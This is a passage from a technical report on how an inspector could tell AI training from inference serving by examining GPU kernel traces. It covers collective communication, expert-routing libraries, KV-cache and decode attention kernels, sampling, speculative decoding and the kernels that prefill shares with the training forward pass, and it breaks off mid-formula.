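Some all-reduce kernels are fairly distinctive of serving because developers wrote them for small messages. A ring all-reduce among eight GPUs takes 14 sequential steps, and each step adds a delay. In a one-shot all-reduce, which Jiang and colleagues call "direct", each GPU instead gets the complete arrays of all the others and adds them to its own.

For the decode batch of 64, each GPU then receives 3.5 MiB instead of about 0.9 MiB. The extra data hardly matters at this size, and the GPUs avoid most of the waiting. For the 16 GB of gradients, each would receive 112 GB instead of 28 GB, which makes the method a poor choice for data-parallel training. vLLM's one-shot kernel is `cross_device_reduce_1stage`, and its two-stage kernel for larger messages performs a reduce-scatter and an all-gather in one launch.

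Xu and colleagues switched off vLLM's own all-reduce so that all traffic would go through NCCL. The counts and shapes they report should also hold on ordinary servers, but the kernel names often won't, so a search for names that begin with `nccl` could miss most of the communication in a default installation. A one-shot kernel is evidence of small messages among a few GPUs, which is typical of decode, though a training program could call the same kernel for a small all-reduce.

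The number format in a kernel's name can also help distinguish training from serving. Many training programs add up gradients in 32-bit numbers to limit rounding errors. Jiang and colleagues write that the main serving programs use 16-bit formats when the network switch does the adding. A long series of large `f32` reductions would therefore suggest gradient reduction. But 16-bit reductions don't rule out training, because developers can also reduce gradients in 16 bits to halve the traffic.

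### Reduce-scatter in inference

Serving can use reduce-scatter too if it runs with sequence parallelism, so the kernel's presence doesn't prove that a job is training. It still looks like the most promising name to search for, because sharded training uses it for gradients and the serving runs of Xu and colleagues contained none. In ordinary tensor parallelism, every GPU repeats the normalizations and additions for all tokens, while sequence parallelism gives each GPU only its share of the tokens for these operations. A reduce-scatter after a projection adds up the partial results and distributes the tokens, and an all-gather brings them back together before the next projection. Together, these two operations replace one all-reduce and move the same amount of data.

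Developers introduced the technique for training, but it does not require gradients. Mirzaei and Mitra list reduce-scatter and all-gather among the collectives in "different distributed training and inference frameworks". An inspector who treated every reduce-scatter as gradient reduction would raise false alarms on inference servers that use the technique.

Payload size usually distinguishes a sequence-parallel reduce-scatter from a gradient reduce-scatter. With 8,192 tokens, the sequence-parallel operation takes in 64 MiB on each GPU and outputs 8 MiB, and a smaller batch reduces both. The gradient reduce-scatter for a layer takes in 436 MB regardless of batch size. A single observation could still mislead, since a prefill of 53,250 tokens would produce exactly the same payload as one layer's gradients. The number of calls would then help, because sequence parallelism needs two reduce-scatters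 in each layer's forward pass, while gradient reduction normally needs one per layer after its backward pass.

### DeepEP and the traffic among experts

Mixture-of-experts models test communication signatures more closely, because developers have written libraries specifically for training and serving them. Each GPU holds some of the experts. An operation called dispatch sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and another called combine returns the experts' outputs and sums them. Both are all-to-all exchanges with unequal message sizes, since some experts are chosen more often than others.

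DeepSeek's *DeepEP* is a widely copied library for these two operations. Ecosyste.ms' *DeepEP* dates its public repository to 17 February 2025. The README of the first version, with updates from April and June 2025, describes two sets of kernels:

| | "Normal" kernels | Low-latency kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and prefill | Decode |
| Functions | `dispatch`, `combine` | `low_latency_dispatch`, `low_latency_combine` |
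| Tokens per batch in DeepSeek's tests | 4,096 | 128 |
| Work with CUDA graphs | Only with a special setting, within one machine | Yes |

In both tests, each token had a vector of 7,168 numbers and went to eight experts. At one byte per number, a dispatch moves at most 235 MB for the larger batch and 7.3 MB for the smaller. A trace with `low_latency_dispatch` was good evidence of decode. But training and prefill used the same kernels, even in this version, which had separate code for different workloads.

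Version 2 of DeepSeek's *DeepEP* removed the remaining distinction. According to its README, training, prefill and decode now share a single interface, `ElasticBuffer`, with one `dispatch` and one `combine`. The README is undated, but BestHub lists a 23 April 2026 report on the release. The library still supports the older functions, so their names remain useful when they appear, but their absence no longer suggests that a job isn't decoding.

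The functions don't distinguish the forward from the backward pass either, because both use dispatch and combine. Dispatch copies a token to several experts, so the token's gradient is the sum of the gradients that come back from the copies. If two copies come back with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 for some entry, the gradient of the original is 0.2. Combine computes this sum. In the forward pass, combine adds the experts' outputs, so its backward pass sends the same gradient to each of those experts, which is a dispatch. DeepSeek's example code implements the backward pass this way.

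The forward and backward passes through an expert layer make their calls in the same order. The forward pass runs dispatch, the expert multiplications and combine. The backward pass goes through the layer in reverse and replaces each operation with its counterpart, so it runs the same sequence. An inspector who saw only communication kernels would find two dispatch-and-combine pairs per layer for each training pass and one for each prefill, and could not tell which pair was which. The multiplications between dispatch and combine make the pairs easier to tell apart, because the backward pass also computes the experts' weight gradients.

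The call arguments give some indication of whether a call belongs to the forward or backward pass. In the forward pass, `dispatch` normally receives a list of the experts chosen for each token and returns a handle, which records the routing. The backward call reuses that handle instead of taking a new list, but DeepSeek's decode example can also reuse a handle when the routing hasn't changed. The weights argument of `combine` is a better clue. In DeepSeek's version 2 examples, only the backward pass supplies it, using the gradients of the routing weights. This clue depends on how developers write their code, and a list of kernels wouldn't include it.

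*NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar library from NVIDIA, in which `ncclEpDispatch` and `ncclEpCombine` serve every workload. It has a low-latency mode for decode, designed for 1 to 128 tokens, and a high-throughput mode for training and prefill, designed for 4,096 or more. The program chooses the mode when it sets up a group of GPUs, though the team plans to make the choice automatic. Like DeepEP's old function names, a record of the mode would separate decode from the other workloads but would not distinguish training from prefill. Both companies divided the work by batch size, presumably because which kernel is faster depends on the number of tokens and not on whether there are gradients.

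### Transfers that leave no kernel

Many serving deployments run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up other users' answers. The prefill machine then has to send its KV cache to the decode machine. This transfer happens once per request, in one direction, and its size depends on the length of the prompt. In the running example, it is 131 MB for a 1,000-token prompt and about 1.07 GB for an 8,192-token prompt. Training-only jobs have no close equivalent, although jobs that also generate text may send updated weights from the trainer to the generator.

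This does not appear reliably in GPU traces, which limits its use as a signature of serving. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *HAWK* that GPU-only systems can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads the GPU's memory directly. No GPU kernel has to carry the data. Copying the cache through the host's memory instead would probably leave copy events in the trace, but Park and colleagues found that it took 1.83 to 5.25 times as long for transfers between 20 MB and 2.5 GB. Operators therefore have a strong reason to prefer RDMA.

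The missing transfer matters most on the prefill machine, because its GPUs run only prefill and their traces resemble the forward half of training. Park and colleagues move decode to another kind of chip altogether, using NVIDIA A100s for prefill and Tenstorrent accelerators for decode. An inspector who examined only the GPUs at such a site would find no decode kernels, even though every request was ordinary inference. The outgoing KV caches would explain the absence, but the evidence of them would be in the network card's counters or the serving program's logs.

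Other communication is also moving out of GPU kernels. DeepEP's second version includes experimental transfers for pipeline parallelism that use none of the GPU's processing units. Jiang and colleagues propose a network switch that would run a whole all-reduce while the GPUs only signal that their data is ready. They have built a prototype and simulated an eight-GPU system, but servers don't work this way yet. If such designs spread to training, gradient reduction could also become harder to find in a kernel trace, and inspectors would need network records to see it.

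## Decode attention and key-value cache kernels

Almost every language-model server reads from a KV cache for each token it generates, and ordinary training doesn't need one. The kernels that write and read cached keys and values are therefore the best place to look for positive evidence of serving. However, these kernels have many versions and their names keep changing, and some newer models need only a small cache or none.

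### What one decode step reads

In the running example, each token adds 128 KiB to the cache, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens has a 1 GiB cache. Decode reads all of it for every new token, which takes at least 0.32 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for the weights. Sequences in a batch share the weights but have separate caches, so a GPU that decodes 64 sequences reads more cache than weights once the average sequence is longer than about 1,800 tokens.

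The amount of arithmetic is small by comparison. Take one key-value head and n cached tokens. The GPU reads n keys and n values of 128 numbers each, which comes to 512n bytes at two bytes per number. Each query head needs 256n operations for its scores and another 256n for the weighted average. Four query heads share the key-value head, so the total is 2,048n operations, and the arithmetic intensity is

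2,048n / 512n = 4 operations per byte

The n cancels, so the result doesn't depend on context length. Since an H100's balance point is about 295 operations per byte, decode attention can use at most 1.4% of the chip's arithmetic rate. For prefill attention over 8,192 tokens, AMD's TraceLens formulas give about 3,300 operations per byte, because thousands of queries share each key.

Measurements on older chips agree. Park and colleagues served Llama 3.1 70B on A100s and found that decode attention reached 1.67% of peak arithmetic throughput, but their profiler showed 22% utilization of the tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units. Part of the gap is presumably due to padding, as with the projections in single-request decode. An inspector who relied on the utilization counter would overestimate how much useful arithmetic the kernel does.

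Some attention designs have high arithmetic intensity even in decode. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) derives the intensity for several designs. It is about 1 when every query head has its own key-value head, and about equal to the group size when several share one. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, which all the query heads use as both key and value, and this raises the intensity to about twice the number of query heads. For DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads, the more exact formula in *GQLA* (2026) gives 242 operations per byte with one query token and 484 with two, the model's default. Because 484 is above the H100's balance point, an inspector who looked for decode only in memory-bound attention would miss this model.

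### Paged attention step by step

Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, a server may reserve one contiguous block of memory for the longest possible answer, and most of that block then stays empty. Singh cites measurements in which such reservations wasted 60–80% of cache memory, while paged attention wasted less than 4%.

Paged attention divides the cache into fixed-size blocks, typically of 16 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a block takes up 64 KiB in each layer, or 2 MiB across all 32 layers. Each sequence has a block table that lists its blocks in order, and the blocks can be anywhere in the cache. For example, if a sequence has 38 tokens and its block table is 7, 2, 19, the newest token is number 37, counting from zero. Since 37 = 2 × 16 + 5, it belongs at position 5 of the third block in the table, which is block 19. FlashInfer's documentation defines a token's slot as the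 block number times the block size plus the position, so this token's slot is 19 × 16 + 5 = 309.

For this token, each layer goes through the following steps:

1. A projection computes the token's query, key and value.
2. A cache kernel writes the key and value to slot 309.
3. The attention kernel looks up the first entry in the block table, loads the 16 keys in block 7 and computes a score for each.
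4. It takes the exponential of each score, multiplies the block's values by the results and adds them to a running total. It also keeps a running sum of the exponentials.
5. It does the same for block 2 and for the six filled positions of block 19.
6. It divides the total by the sum of the exponentials, which completes the softmax.

In practice the kernel also subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials, because large scores would otherwise overflow.

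If a trace records operator arguments, a block table among them is a strong sign of serving. Training attention takes queries, keys and values of the same length and has no cache, so it needs no block table. FlashInfer's interface to TensorRT-LLM's decode kernel takes the cache, the block tables and the sequence lengths as separate arguments.

An attention kernel can run without block tables. *PackInfer* (Ning, Zhang and Lai, 2026) copies scattered blocks into contiguous buffers, then runs the same kind of packed attention kernel for prefill and decode. It repeats the grouping every 20 to 40 decode steps because the sequences grow at different rates. On such a server, an inspector would see fewer paged reads but regular bursts of copying.

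### Split and merge kernels

A GPU's processing units run a kernel's thread blocks in parallel. An H100 has 132 of these units. In training and prefill, thousands of query tokens provide more than enough blocks to occupy them all. When Llama 3 8B decodes for a single user, the natural division is one block for each of the eight key-value heads, which would leave 124 units idle.

Decode kernels therefore also divide the cache. Splitting 8,192 cached tokens into 16 parts of 512 gives 128 pieces, enough to occupy nearly the whole chip. Each thread block computes attention over its own part and returns an output Oᵢ together with its sum of exponentials sᵢ. The final output is

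O = Σᵢ sᵢ · Oᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

If one part has a sum of 3 and an output of 10 for some entry, and another has a sum of 1 and an output of 2, the merged entry is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8.

The merge can't start until every part is ready. vLLM's *Triton Attention Backend Deep Dive* (2026) explains that Triton has no way to make all the thread blocks of a kernel wait for one another, so vLLM launches a second kernel to merge the results. The extra launch takes time, and vLLM uses rules of thumb to decide whether the split is worthwhile. With 17 or more sequences in the batch, the key-value heads of Llama 3 8B provide more pieces of work than an H100 has streaming multiprocessors, even without splitting. A busy server may therefore rarely need a split-and-merge pair, though finding one is good evidence of decode.

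Splitting also helps when many requests begin with the same long document. *CoDec* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reads the shared part of the cache once for all the requests, then merges the result with each request's own part. This reduced memory access in decode attention by an average factor of 120.9 compared with FlashDecoding, a widely used split kernel. It also raises the arithmetic intensity of the shared part. In the running example, the intensity rises from 4 to about 256 operations per byte if 64 users share a document.

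The merge on its own is weaker evidence than the paged read, because some training jobs on very long texts split each sequence across several GPUs and also have to merge partial attention results.

### Writing, copying and swapping blocks

The cache write may be the most useful of these kernels to an inspector, because it runs in both phases of serving. Prefill writes the keys and values of a whole prompt, and decode writes those of one token per sequence. A machine that handles only prefill still produces this signature. vLLM has a Triton version, `reshape_and_cache_kernel_flash`, whose inputs include the new keys and values, the two cache arrays and a list of slots.

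The key-value cache write may not appear as its own operator in the trace. vLLM lets each attention implementation declare whether its attention call also updates the cache, and by default it does. Someone counting operators could then see a single event that covers both the attention computation and the cache write.

Some servers compress keys and values as they write them. One vLLM function computes a scale for each token and head by dividing the largest absolute entry by the largest number the storage format can hold. With 8-bit integers, whose limit is 127, a largest entry of 6.35 gives a scale of 0.05, so the function stores an entry of 1 as 20. An 8-bit cache halves the bytes that decode reads and doubles the intensity to about 8. Low-precision training also computes scales like these, so the slot list is better evidence of serving than compression is.

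Several sequences can share cache blocks, as when a user asks for three answers to one prompt. Before the server adds one answer's keys and values to a partly filled shared block, it copies the block for that answer. In the running example, this moves only 2 MiB. When GPU memory runs short, a server can also swap blocks to the host's memory and bring them back later. The resulting transfers between GPU and host appear in the trace, but they are weak evidence of serving because some training jobs move activations or optimizer averages to the host for the same reason.

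### Kernel names in current serving software

An old list of decode kernels could miss most current servers. According to sword865's *A Code Walkthrough of vLLM Paged Attention*, early versions of vLLM used FlashAttention for prefill and their own kernels, `paged_attention_v1` and `paged_attention_v2`, for decode. vLLM's *Paged Attention* explains this original design but now opens with a warning that it no longer describes the code in use. vLLM can now run attention through FlashAttention, FlashInfer, its own Triton code (the default on AMD GPUs) or several other implementations.

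These are some of the names an inspector might find:

| Software | Name | Type | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | `triton_unified_attention` | Source file | Paged attention in prefill and decode |
| vLLM | `reshape_and_cache_kernel_flash` | Kernel | Cache write |
| FlashInfer | `BatchDecodeWithPagedKVCacheKernel` | Kernel | Decode attention |
| FlashInfer | `PersistentVariableLengthMergeStatesKernel` | Kernel | Merge |
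| TensorRT-LLM, through FlashInfer | `trtllm_batch_decode_with_kv_cache` | Host function | Decode attention |
| FlashAttention | `flash_attn_with_kvcache` | Host function | Decode attention |
| Triton-distributed | `kernel_gqa_fwd_batch_decode_split_kv_persistent` | Kernel | Split decode attention |
| Triton-distributed | `kernel_inter_rank_gqa_fwd_batch_decode_combine_kv` | Kernel | Merge across GPUs |

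The two FlashInfer kernel names come from a developer's walkthrough of the code, *flashinfer attention kernel分析*. FlashInfer's *Single Request Decoding* documents the matching Python class, `BatchDecodeWithPagedKVCacheWrapper`. SGLang can use FlashInfer too, so its traces may contain the same kernels as vLLM's. The last two entries, from Triton-distributed's *Flash Decode*, are for caches that several GPUs share.

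vLLM's Triton code handles prefill, decode and mixed steps, so its name indicates serving but not the phase. In the server that Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes, `flash_attn_with_kvcache` handles only batches with exactly one query token per sequence, so its name is more specific there. Host functions don't appear in a graph replay, and the kernels they launch may have quite different names.

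### Sampling kernels

After the last layer, the server has about 128,000 scores for each sequence and must pick a token. Many servers first remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With k = 2, the first two remain, and rescaling turns their probabilities into 0.625 and 0.375. With p = 0.9, the first three remain, because the first two add up to only 0.8.

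FlashInfer lists top-k, top-p and combined sampling among its operations. Ordinary training has no reason to run them, because the training data already contains the next token. However, "top-k" in a kernel name doesn't by itself indicate sampling, because mixture-of-experts models also use a top-k operation to choose experts, in both training and serving. The input width distinguishes the two uses, since a model has perhaps a few hundred experts but about 128,000 possible tokens.

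Sampling can also happen outside the GPU. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) profiled phone software that copies the probabilities to the CPU before sampling, so the GPU trace contains a copy but no sampling kernel. For a batch of 64, this copy would move about 33 MB per token at four bytes per number, which is a good reason to sample on the GPU in large servers.

### The rhythm of decode

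For each layer of Llama 3 8B, an efficient server runs about ten kernels during decode: two normalizations, four projections (with query, key and value merged into one, and gate and up into another), the feed-forward activation, a small kernel that encodes token positions, the cache write, and attention. Each new token therefore takes about 320 kernels across the 32 layers, followed by the final projection and sampling.

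For 64 users with 1,000 cached tokens each, an H100 needs at least 4.5 milliseconds to read the weights and 2.5 milliseconds to read the caches, or 7 milliseconds per decode step. The training step in the running example took about one second. An inspector might recognize this difference in a trace without useful kernel names, though a training job with a small model and small batches could also have short steps.

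Servers often replay each decode step as a CUDA graph. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains that decode suits this well because each request contributes one token, so the shapes depend mainly on the number of requests. SGLang can therefore record one full graph for each of a set of batch sizes. If those sizes included 8 and 16, a batch of 13 could run in the graph for 16 with three unused slots. The shapes in the trace would then overstate the number of requests.

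vLLM's dispatcher chooses between a full graph, a piecewise graph and no graph at each step. In piecewise mode, vLLM runs attention outside the graph and replays most other operations from it. This helps an inspector because the host events for attention remain in the trace, while those for the less informative projections disappear.

Graph replay can also hide the context length. A graph normally fixes the number of thread blocks in each kernel, so vLLM's developers designed an attention kernel that always launches with the same number of blocks and reads the actual amount of work from GPU memory. Such a kernel has the same launch size for 100 cached tokens as for 8,000, and only its duration differs.

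Attention takes longer at each step because the cache keeps growing. Wang, Chai and colleagues measured this while a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 2B generated text on a Pixel 8 Pro phone. The paged attention kernel, `batch_decode_paged_kv`, was the only decode kernel that slowed down as generation went on. Its running time rose almost linearly, reaching 0.9 milliseconds per token by step 250 of a 256-token answer. The feed-forward multiplications took more than 60% of the total time.

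This pattern is hard to attribute to ordinary training, where sequences usually have a fixed length and attention takes about as long in one step as in the next. But it depends on a stable set of requests, such as the single request on the phone. On a busy server, shorter sequences replace long ones that finish, so the total cache may stay about the same size. In the example with 64 users, each step adds 8 MiB to the caches, which takes 2.5 microseconds to read, and a single finished request could cancel many steps of growth.

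The decode step in the phone trace also included a kernel named `fuse_add_norm_prefill`, so searching kernel names for "prefill" would have misclassified part of decode as prefill.

If the operator cooperates, AMD's patches for serving software offer a more direct way to follow each step, by labeling it with the number of prefill and decode requests and their total query and cache lengths. An inspector could check these labels against kernel timings, because the reported cache length implies a minimum running time for attention.

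### Measurements on A100 GPUs

Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured prefill and decode on data-centre GPUs. They ran vLLM 0.9.2 at 16-bit precision on a machine with four A100s and profiled it with NVIDIA's Nsight tools. They tested three dense models and one mixture-of-experts model on chat, summarisation, translation, code and story workloads. They ran without CUDA graphs and used a fixed set of requests for each test, so the results show the kernels clearly but not the irregular arrivals of a real service.

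The largest change from prefill to decode was in how attention uses memory. The L2 cache is fast on-chip memory shared by all the processing units, and its hit rate is the proportion of reads that find their data there. For Llama 3 8B's attention kernels, the hit rate fell by 81.9% in the chat workload and 73.3% in the summary workload. In prefill, many queries reuse the same keys and values while they are still on the chip. In decode, the kernel scans the whole key-value cache for one query per sequence, so it has little to reuse.

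A low hit rate could therefore help an inspector distinguish decode attention from prefill attention, and probably from training attention, though the study included no training runs. Measuring the hit rate requires hardware counters, which an ordinary trace doesn't include.

The mix of kernels was much less useful. Matrix multiplication took most of the time in both phases, and the five most time-consuming kernels accounted for over 90% of prefill and over 85% of decode. The study did find shifts in which part of the model took longest:

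| Phase | Context length | 8-billion-weight model | 32-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1,000–8,000 tokens | Feed-forward | Feed-forward |
| Prefill | Above about 16,000–32,000 | Attention | Attention |
| Decode | 1,000–8,000 tokens | Attention | Feed-forward |
| Decode | Above about 16,000–32,000 | Attention | Attention |

The rows for very long contexts rely on earlier studies. Byte counts make the decode result for the smaller model plausible. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward weights occupy 11.3 GB and the attention projection weights 2.7 GB. If attention includes its projections, it reads as many bytes as the feed-forward layers when the batch holds 65,536 cached tokens, or eight sequences of 8,192. The summary workload used eight prompts of that length. A larger model has many more feed-forward weights but not a proportionally larger cache, so it needs longer contexts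 or more users before the two read equal amounts.

Wang, Ning and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which attention took 90% of the total time for Llama 3.1 8B with 100,000-token prompts and 128-token answers. The dominant operation depends so heavily on the model, the context and the batch that an inspector can't use it to identify decode without knowing all three.

### Speculative decoding

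Speculative decoding gives decode several query tokens per sequence instead of the usual one. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, proposes the tokens. The main model then processes them all in one pass, and a small kernel accepts or rejects them. In the standard method, if the draft gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.4, the kernel accepts the token with probability 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. When it rejects a token, it discards the later ones and samples a replacement. This method gives the output the same probability distribution as ordinary decode.

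With four proposed tokens for each of 64 users, the main model processes 320 tokens at once, because each sequence also includes its last confirmed token. This raises the gate projection from 63 to about 291 operations per byte, almost exactly the H100's balance point, but raises decode attention only from 4 to about 20. An inspector who relied on the projections could therefore mistake this step for a small prefill, although attention would still be clearly memory-bound.

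The query length is still regular. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* treats a batch as uniform decode if every sequence has one query token, or one plus the number of proposed tokens. Prompt lengths vary much more. Drafting adds another pattern to the trace, which would alternate between short draft passes and a longer pass of the main model, with an acceptance check after each round. SGLang has separate graph runners for several kinds of draft step. Ordinary training has no acceptance check, although reinforcement learning can use speculative decoding when it generates text to train on.

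### Models with a smaller cache or none

Many recent models limit how much of the cache they read. Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, describe three approaches:

| Model | Layers that read the whole context | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 of 60 | Read the last 1,024 tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 of 108 | Keep a state of fixed size |
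| GLM-5.2 | A selection step scans the whole context | Attention reads 2,048 selected tokens |

In Gemma 4, attention time stops growing after 1,024 tokens in five-sixths of the layers, so an inspector has to look for the signature in the other sixth. If every layer stored the same amount per token, attention over a context of 8,192 tokens would read 27% as much data as full attention. In GLM-5.2, the time spent on the selection step grows with the context, but the time spent in the attention kernel does not. The selection step alone is not evidence of serving, because the training trace in *SLAI T-Rex* contained a gradient kernel for a similar component.

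Linear attention removes the cache altogether from the layers that use it. Each head keeps a matrix S, to which decode adds the product of the new key and value before applying the query:

S ← S + kᵀ · v

o = q · S

With 32 heads of dimension 128, S takes 1 MiB per layer at two bytes per number, as much as the cached keys and values of 256 tokens in Llama 3 8B. It stays that size however long the text becomes, so linear-attention layers have no block tables, split caches or growing attention times. An inspector could look for the state update instead. Decode reads and rewrites the state for one token at a time, which is memory-bound work, while training and prefill usually process tokens in larger chunks. A model with only linear-attention layers would run none of the usual cache kernels, but most of the models that Tschand and colleagues discuss keep some full attention, so those kernels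 would also appear in a minority of their layers.

Diffusion language models are a harder case. They start with a stretch of blank tokens, and at each step they run all the positions through the model together and fill in several tokens. In the basic version, every position can attend to every other, so filling in one token changes the keys and values of the rest, and the server can't simply reuse them. Each step then looks like a prefill without a cache write, and attention takes the same time at every step. The remaining evidence of serving would be repeated forward passes over the same number of positions, each followed by a choice of tokens. Some versions generate text in blocks and cache the finished ones, so they do read from the cache, but with a whole block of queries at once. With 32 queries, attention in the running example would reach about 128 operations per byte.

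## Kernels that prefill shares with the training forward pass

Prefill closely resembles the training forward pass and has few kernels of its own. An inspector who sees no backward pass therefore has to rely on fairly small differences to tell them apart.

### Llama 3 8B with 8,192 tokens

Suppose one GPU runs the training forward pass of Llama 3 8B on a sequence of 8,192 tokens, and another prefills a prompt of the same length with the same model, both in 16-bit precision.

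| Operation | Training forward pass | Prefill | Same kernel possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections in the layers | 8,192 rows | 8,192 rows | Yes |
| Attention | 8,192 queries and keys | The same, plus a cache write | Yes |
| Normalization | 8,192 vectors | 8,192 vectors | Yes |
| SiLU and multiplication | 8,192 × 14,336 | 8,192 × 14,336 | Yes |
| Output projection | 8,192 rows | 1 row | Unlikely |

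The projections inside the layers take 114 trillion operations in each pass, and attention takes another 18 trillion. The output projection, which produces the token scores (logits), takes 8.6 trillion operations in training but one billion in prefill. About 94% of the arithmetic in the training forward pass therefore also occurs in prefill, with the same dimensions.

Matrix libraries usually choose a kernel based on the matrices' dimensions, number format and memory layout, and on the chip. If the trainer and the server use the same library and settings, matching GEMMs in prefill and the training forward pass will normally have the same kernel names and take about the same time. FlashAttention's forward kernel can also be identical, as long as the server runs it on freshly computed keys and values rather than a paged cache.

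Kernel names often differ between prefill and training because serving programs fuse more operations. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes heavily optimized kernels in vLLM that combine a normalization with the addition before it, and others for the feed-forward block. Such a kernel is only moderate evidence that the software was written for serving, because training uses the same forward calculation and a developer can import the kernel into a training program.

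One DeepSeek model uses different kernels for training and deployment. DeepSeek's recent models carry several parallel vectors per token between layers and mix them around each block. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three kernels that do this mixing in sequence during pre-training, and a single fused kernel, Mega-mHC, that replaces them in deployment and halves the memory traffic. An inspector who knew the model could use this difference to tell training from deployment, unless DeepSeek also trained with the fused kernel.

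### Logits, saved activations and gradient recording

The output projection is the best place to look for a difference, because ordinary training needs scores at every position and ordinary prefill needs them only at the last. In the running example, the training scores fill 2.1 GB at two bytes per number. Computing them takes about 21 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second, while reading the same weights for prefill's single row takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The number of rows in the output projection divided by the number in the layer projections is 1 for training and 1/8,192 for this prefill. Some training programs process the output projection in pieces to save memory, so an inspector should add up the rows over the whole pass.

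Prompt log-probabilities are an exception. Some servers return, on request, the log-probability that the model gave to each token of the prompt, which users need to measure how well a model predicts a text. To do this, the server computes scores at all 8,192 positions and looks up the entry for the actual next token at each one. This is the cross-entropy calculation without the final average, so neither the scores nor a log-softmax over them proves that a loss will follow.

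In some new models the two passes differ much earlier. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper half of the layers takes its long-range keys and values from the output of the middle layer. Prefill can therefore run the whole prompt through the lower half and only the last few tokens through the upper half, which saves nearly half the computation. Training can't take this shortcut because it needs a prediction at every position. During prefill, an inspector would see thousands of rows in the lower layers and far fewer in the upper ones. SGLang offers a similar shortcut that operators have to switch on, but LMSYS (2026) notes that this shortcut can't return log-probabilities for the input. Prefill on a server that provides them, or that leaves the option off, may look like training again.

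Saving results for the backward pass adds no kernels to the trace, because autograd keeps arrays that the forward pass has already produced. The saved results do show up in memory use, which PyTorch's profiler records only if the developer asks for it. In training, memory use climbs by hundreds of megabytes with every layer, while prefill can reuse the same memory for each layer. With full activation recomputation, training saves only 67 MB per layer, compared with the 34 MB that prefill adds to the KV cache. Even so, a server's memory use will probably stay flat during prefill, because most servers reserve the cache at startup.

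FlashAttention's saved softmax statistics are weaker evidence. They take up 1 MiB per layer in the running example, and split decode kernels store the same kind of number to merge their results. The forward kernel may write them even when no backward pass follows.

Cache writes remain the best positive evidence of prefill. Gradient recording is much less useful, because it appears only in host events and a job with recording switched off may still belong to a training program. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) lists a trainer's forward pass with and without autograd as separate cases, because reinforcement learning also needs probabilities that no gradient passes through.

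### DeepGEMM's kernel families

DeepSeek's matrix library divides its expert multiplications largely by the shape of the work, and this puts training and prefill together. *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) documents three grouped functions for mixture-of-experts models:

| Function | Intended use | What varies between experts |
|---|---|---|
| `m_grouped_fp8_gemm_nt_contiguous` | Training forward pass, prefill | Number of rows |
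| `m_grouped_fp8_gemm_nt_masked` | Decode with CUDA graphs | Number of rows in use |
| `k_grouped_fp8_gemm_tn_contiguous` | Weight gradients | Inner size |

In the contiguous layout, the program stores all the experts' tokens end to end in one array and pads each expert's share to a whole number of blocks. With blocks of 128 rows, experts that receive 300, 50 and 130 tokens take up 384, 128 and 256 rows. The layout suits large batches, where padding wastes relatively little.

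Decode with a CUDA graph needs the masked layout, because the host fixes the launches before the model has chosen any experts. This layout gives every expert the same amount of space and uses a mask to mark how much of it holds real tokens, so the kernel computes only those parts. The masked function is therefore good evidence of decode. The K-grouped function, which sums over each expert's tokens, is good evidence of a backward pass. Both training and serving use the contiguous function.

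The overlap also appears in production software. vLLM's code for expert layers calls the contiguous function twice per layer, once for the merged gate and up projections and once for the down projection. A training forward pass through the same layer needs the same two matrix multiplications. Between the two calls, vLLM can run a fused kernel that applies SiLU, multiplies the two branches and converts the result to 8-bit numbers. vLLM falls back to Triton kernels when a matrix has unsuitable dimensions, so these function names may not appear even on a server with DeepGEMM installed.

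The two letters in the function names indicate whether each matrix is transposed, which may help a little in telling training from prefill. If the program stores its weights in PyTorch's usual layout, the forward pass needs the `nt` version and the input gradient needs `nn`, which the library also offers in contiguous form. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips the library supports only `nt`, so a training program has to rearrange the weights before computing the input gradient, and the letters no longer distinguish the two passes. These are all host functions, and a trace of GPU kernels may show other names.

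In April 2026 DeepSeek added a fused kernel, Mega MoE, that performs a whole expert layer, from dispatch to combine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the kernel divides the experts into waves. While the GPU computes one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back the results of finished waves. The design ran 1.50–1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions on general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast on latency-sensitive work such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

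A trace of Mega MoE contains one event in place of separate dispatch, multiplication and combine kernels, so an inspector can no longer measure each expert multiplication or tell prefill from decode by which function was called. The new kernel looks more like inference than training because it uses 4-bit expert weights and its documented interface returns only the layer's output. A backward pass also needs the gate and up values. A trainer could recompute them, but a separate kernel for training seems more likely.

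### Chunked prefill and mixed batches

The comparison so far assumes that a server processes a whole prompt at once, but many servers use chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces and runs one piece per step together with the next token of every other request. Without chunking, the other requests would stall until the prefill finished. At the arithmetic rate used above, the 8,192-token prefill takes about a third of a second, as long as nearly fifty of the 7-millisecond decode steps calculated earlier for 64 users.

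AMD gives a formula for the attention work in one chunk. With the 32 query heads and 128-number vectors of Llama 3 8B, each layer needs

4,096 · (4 · q · k − 2 · q²)

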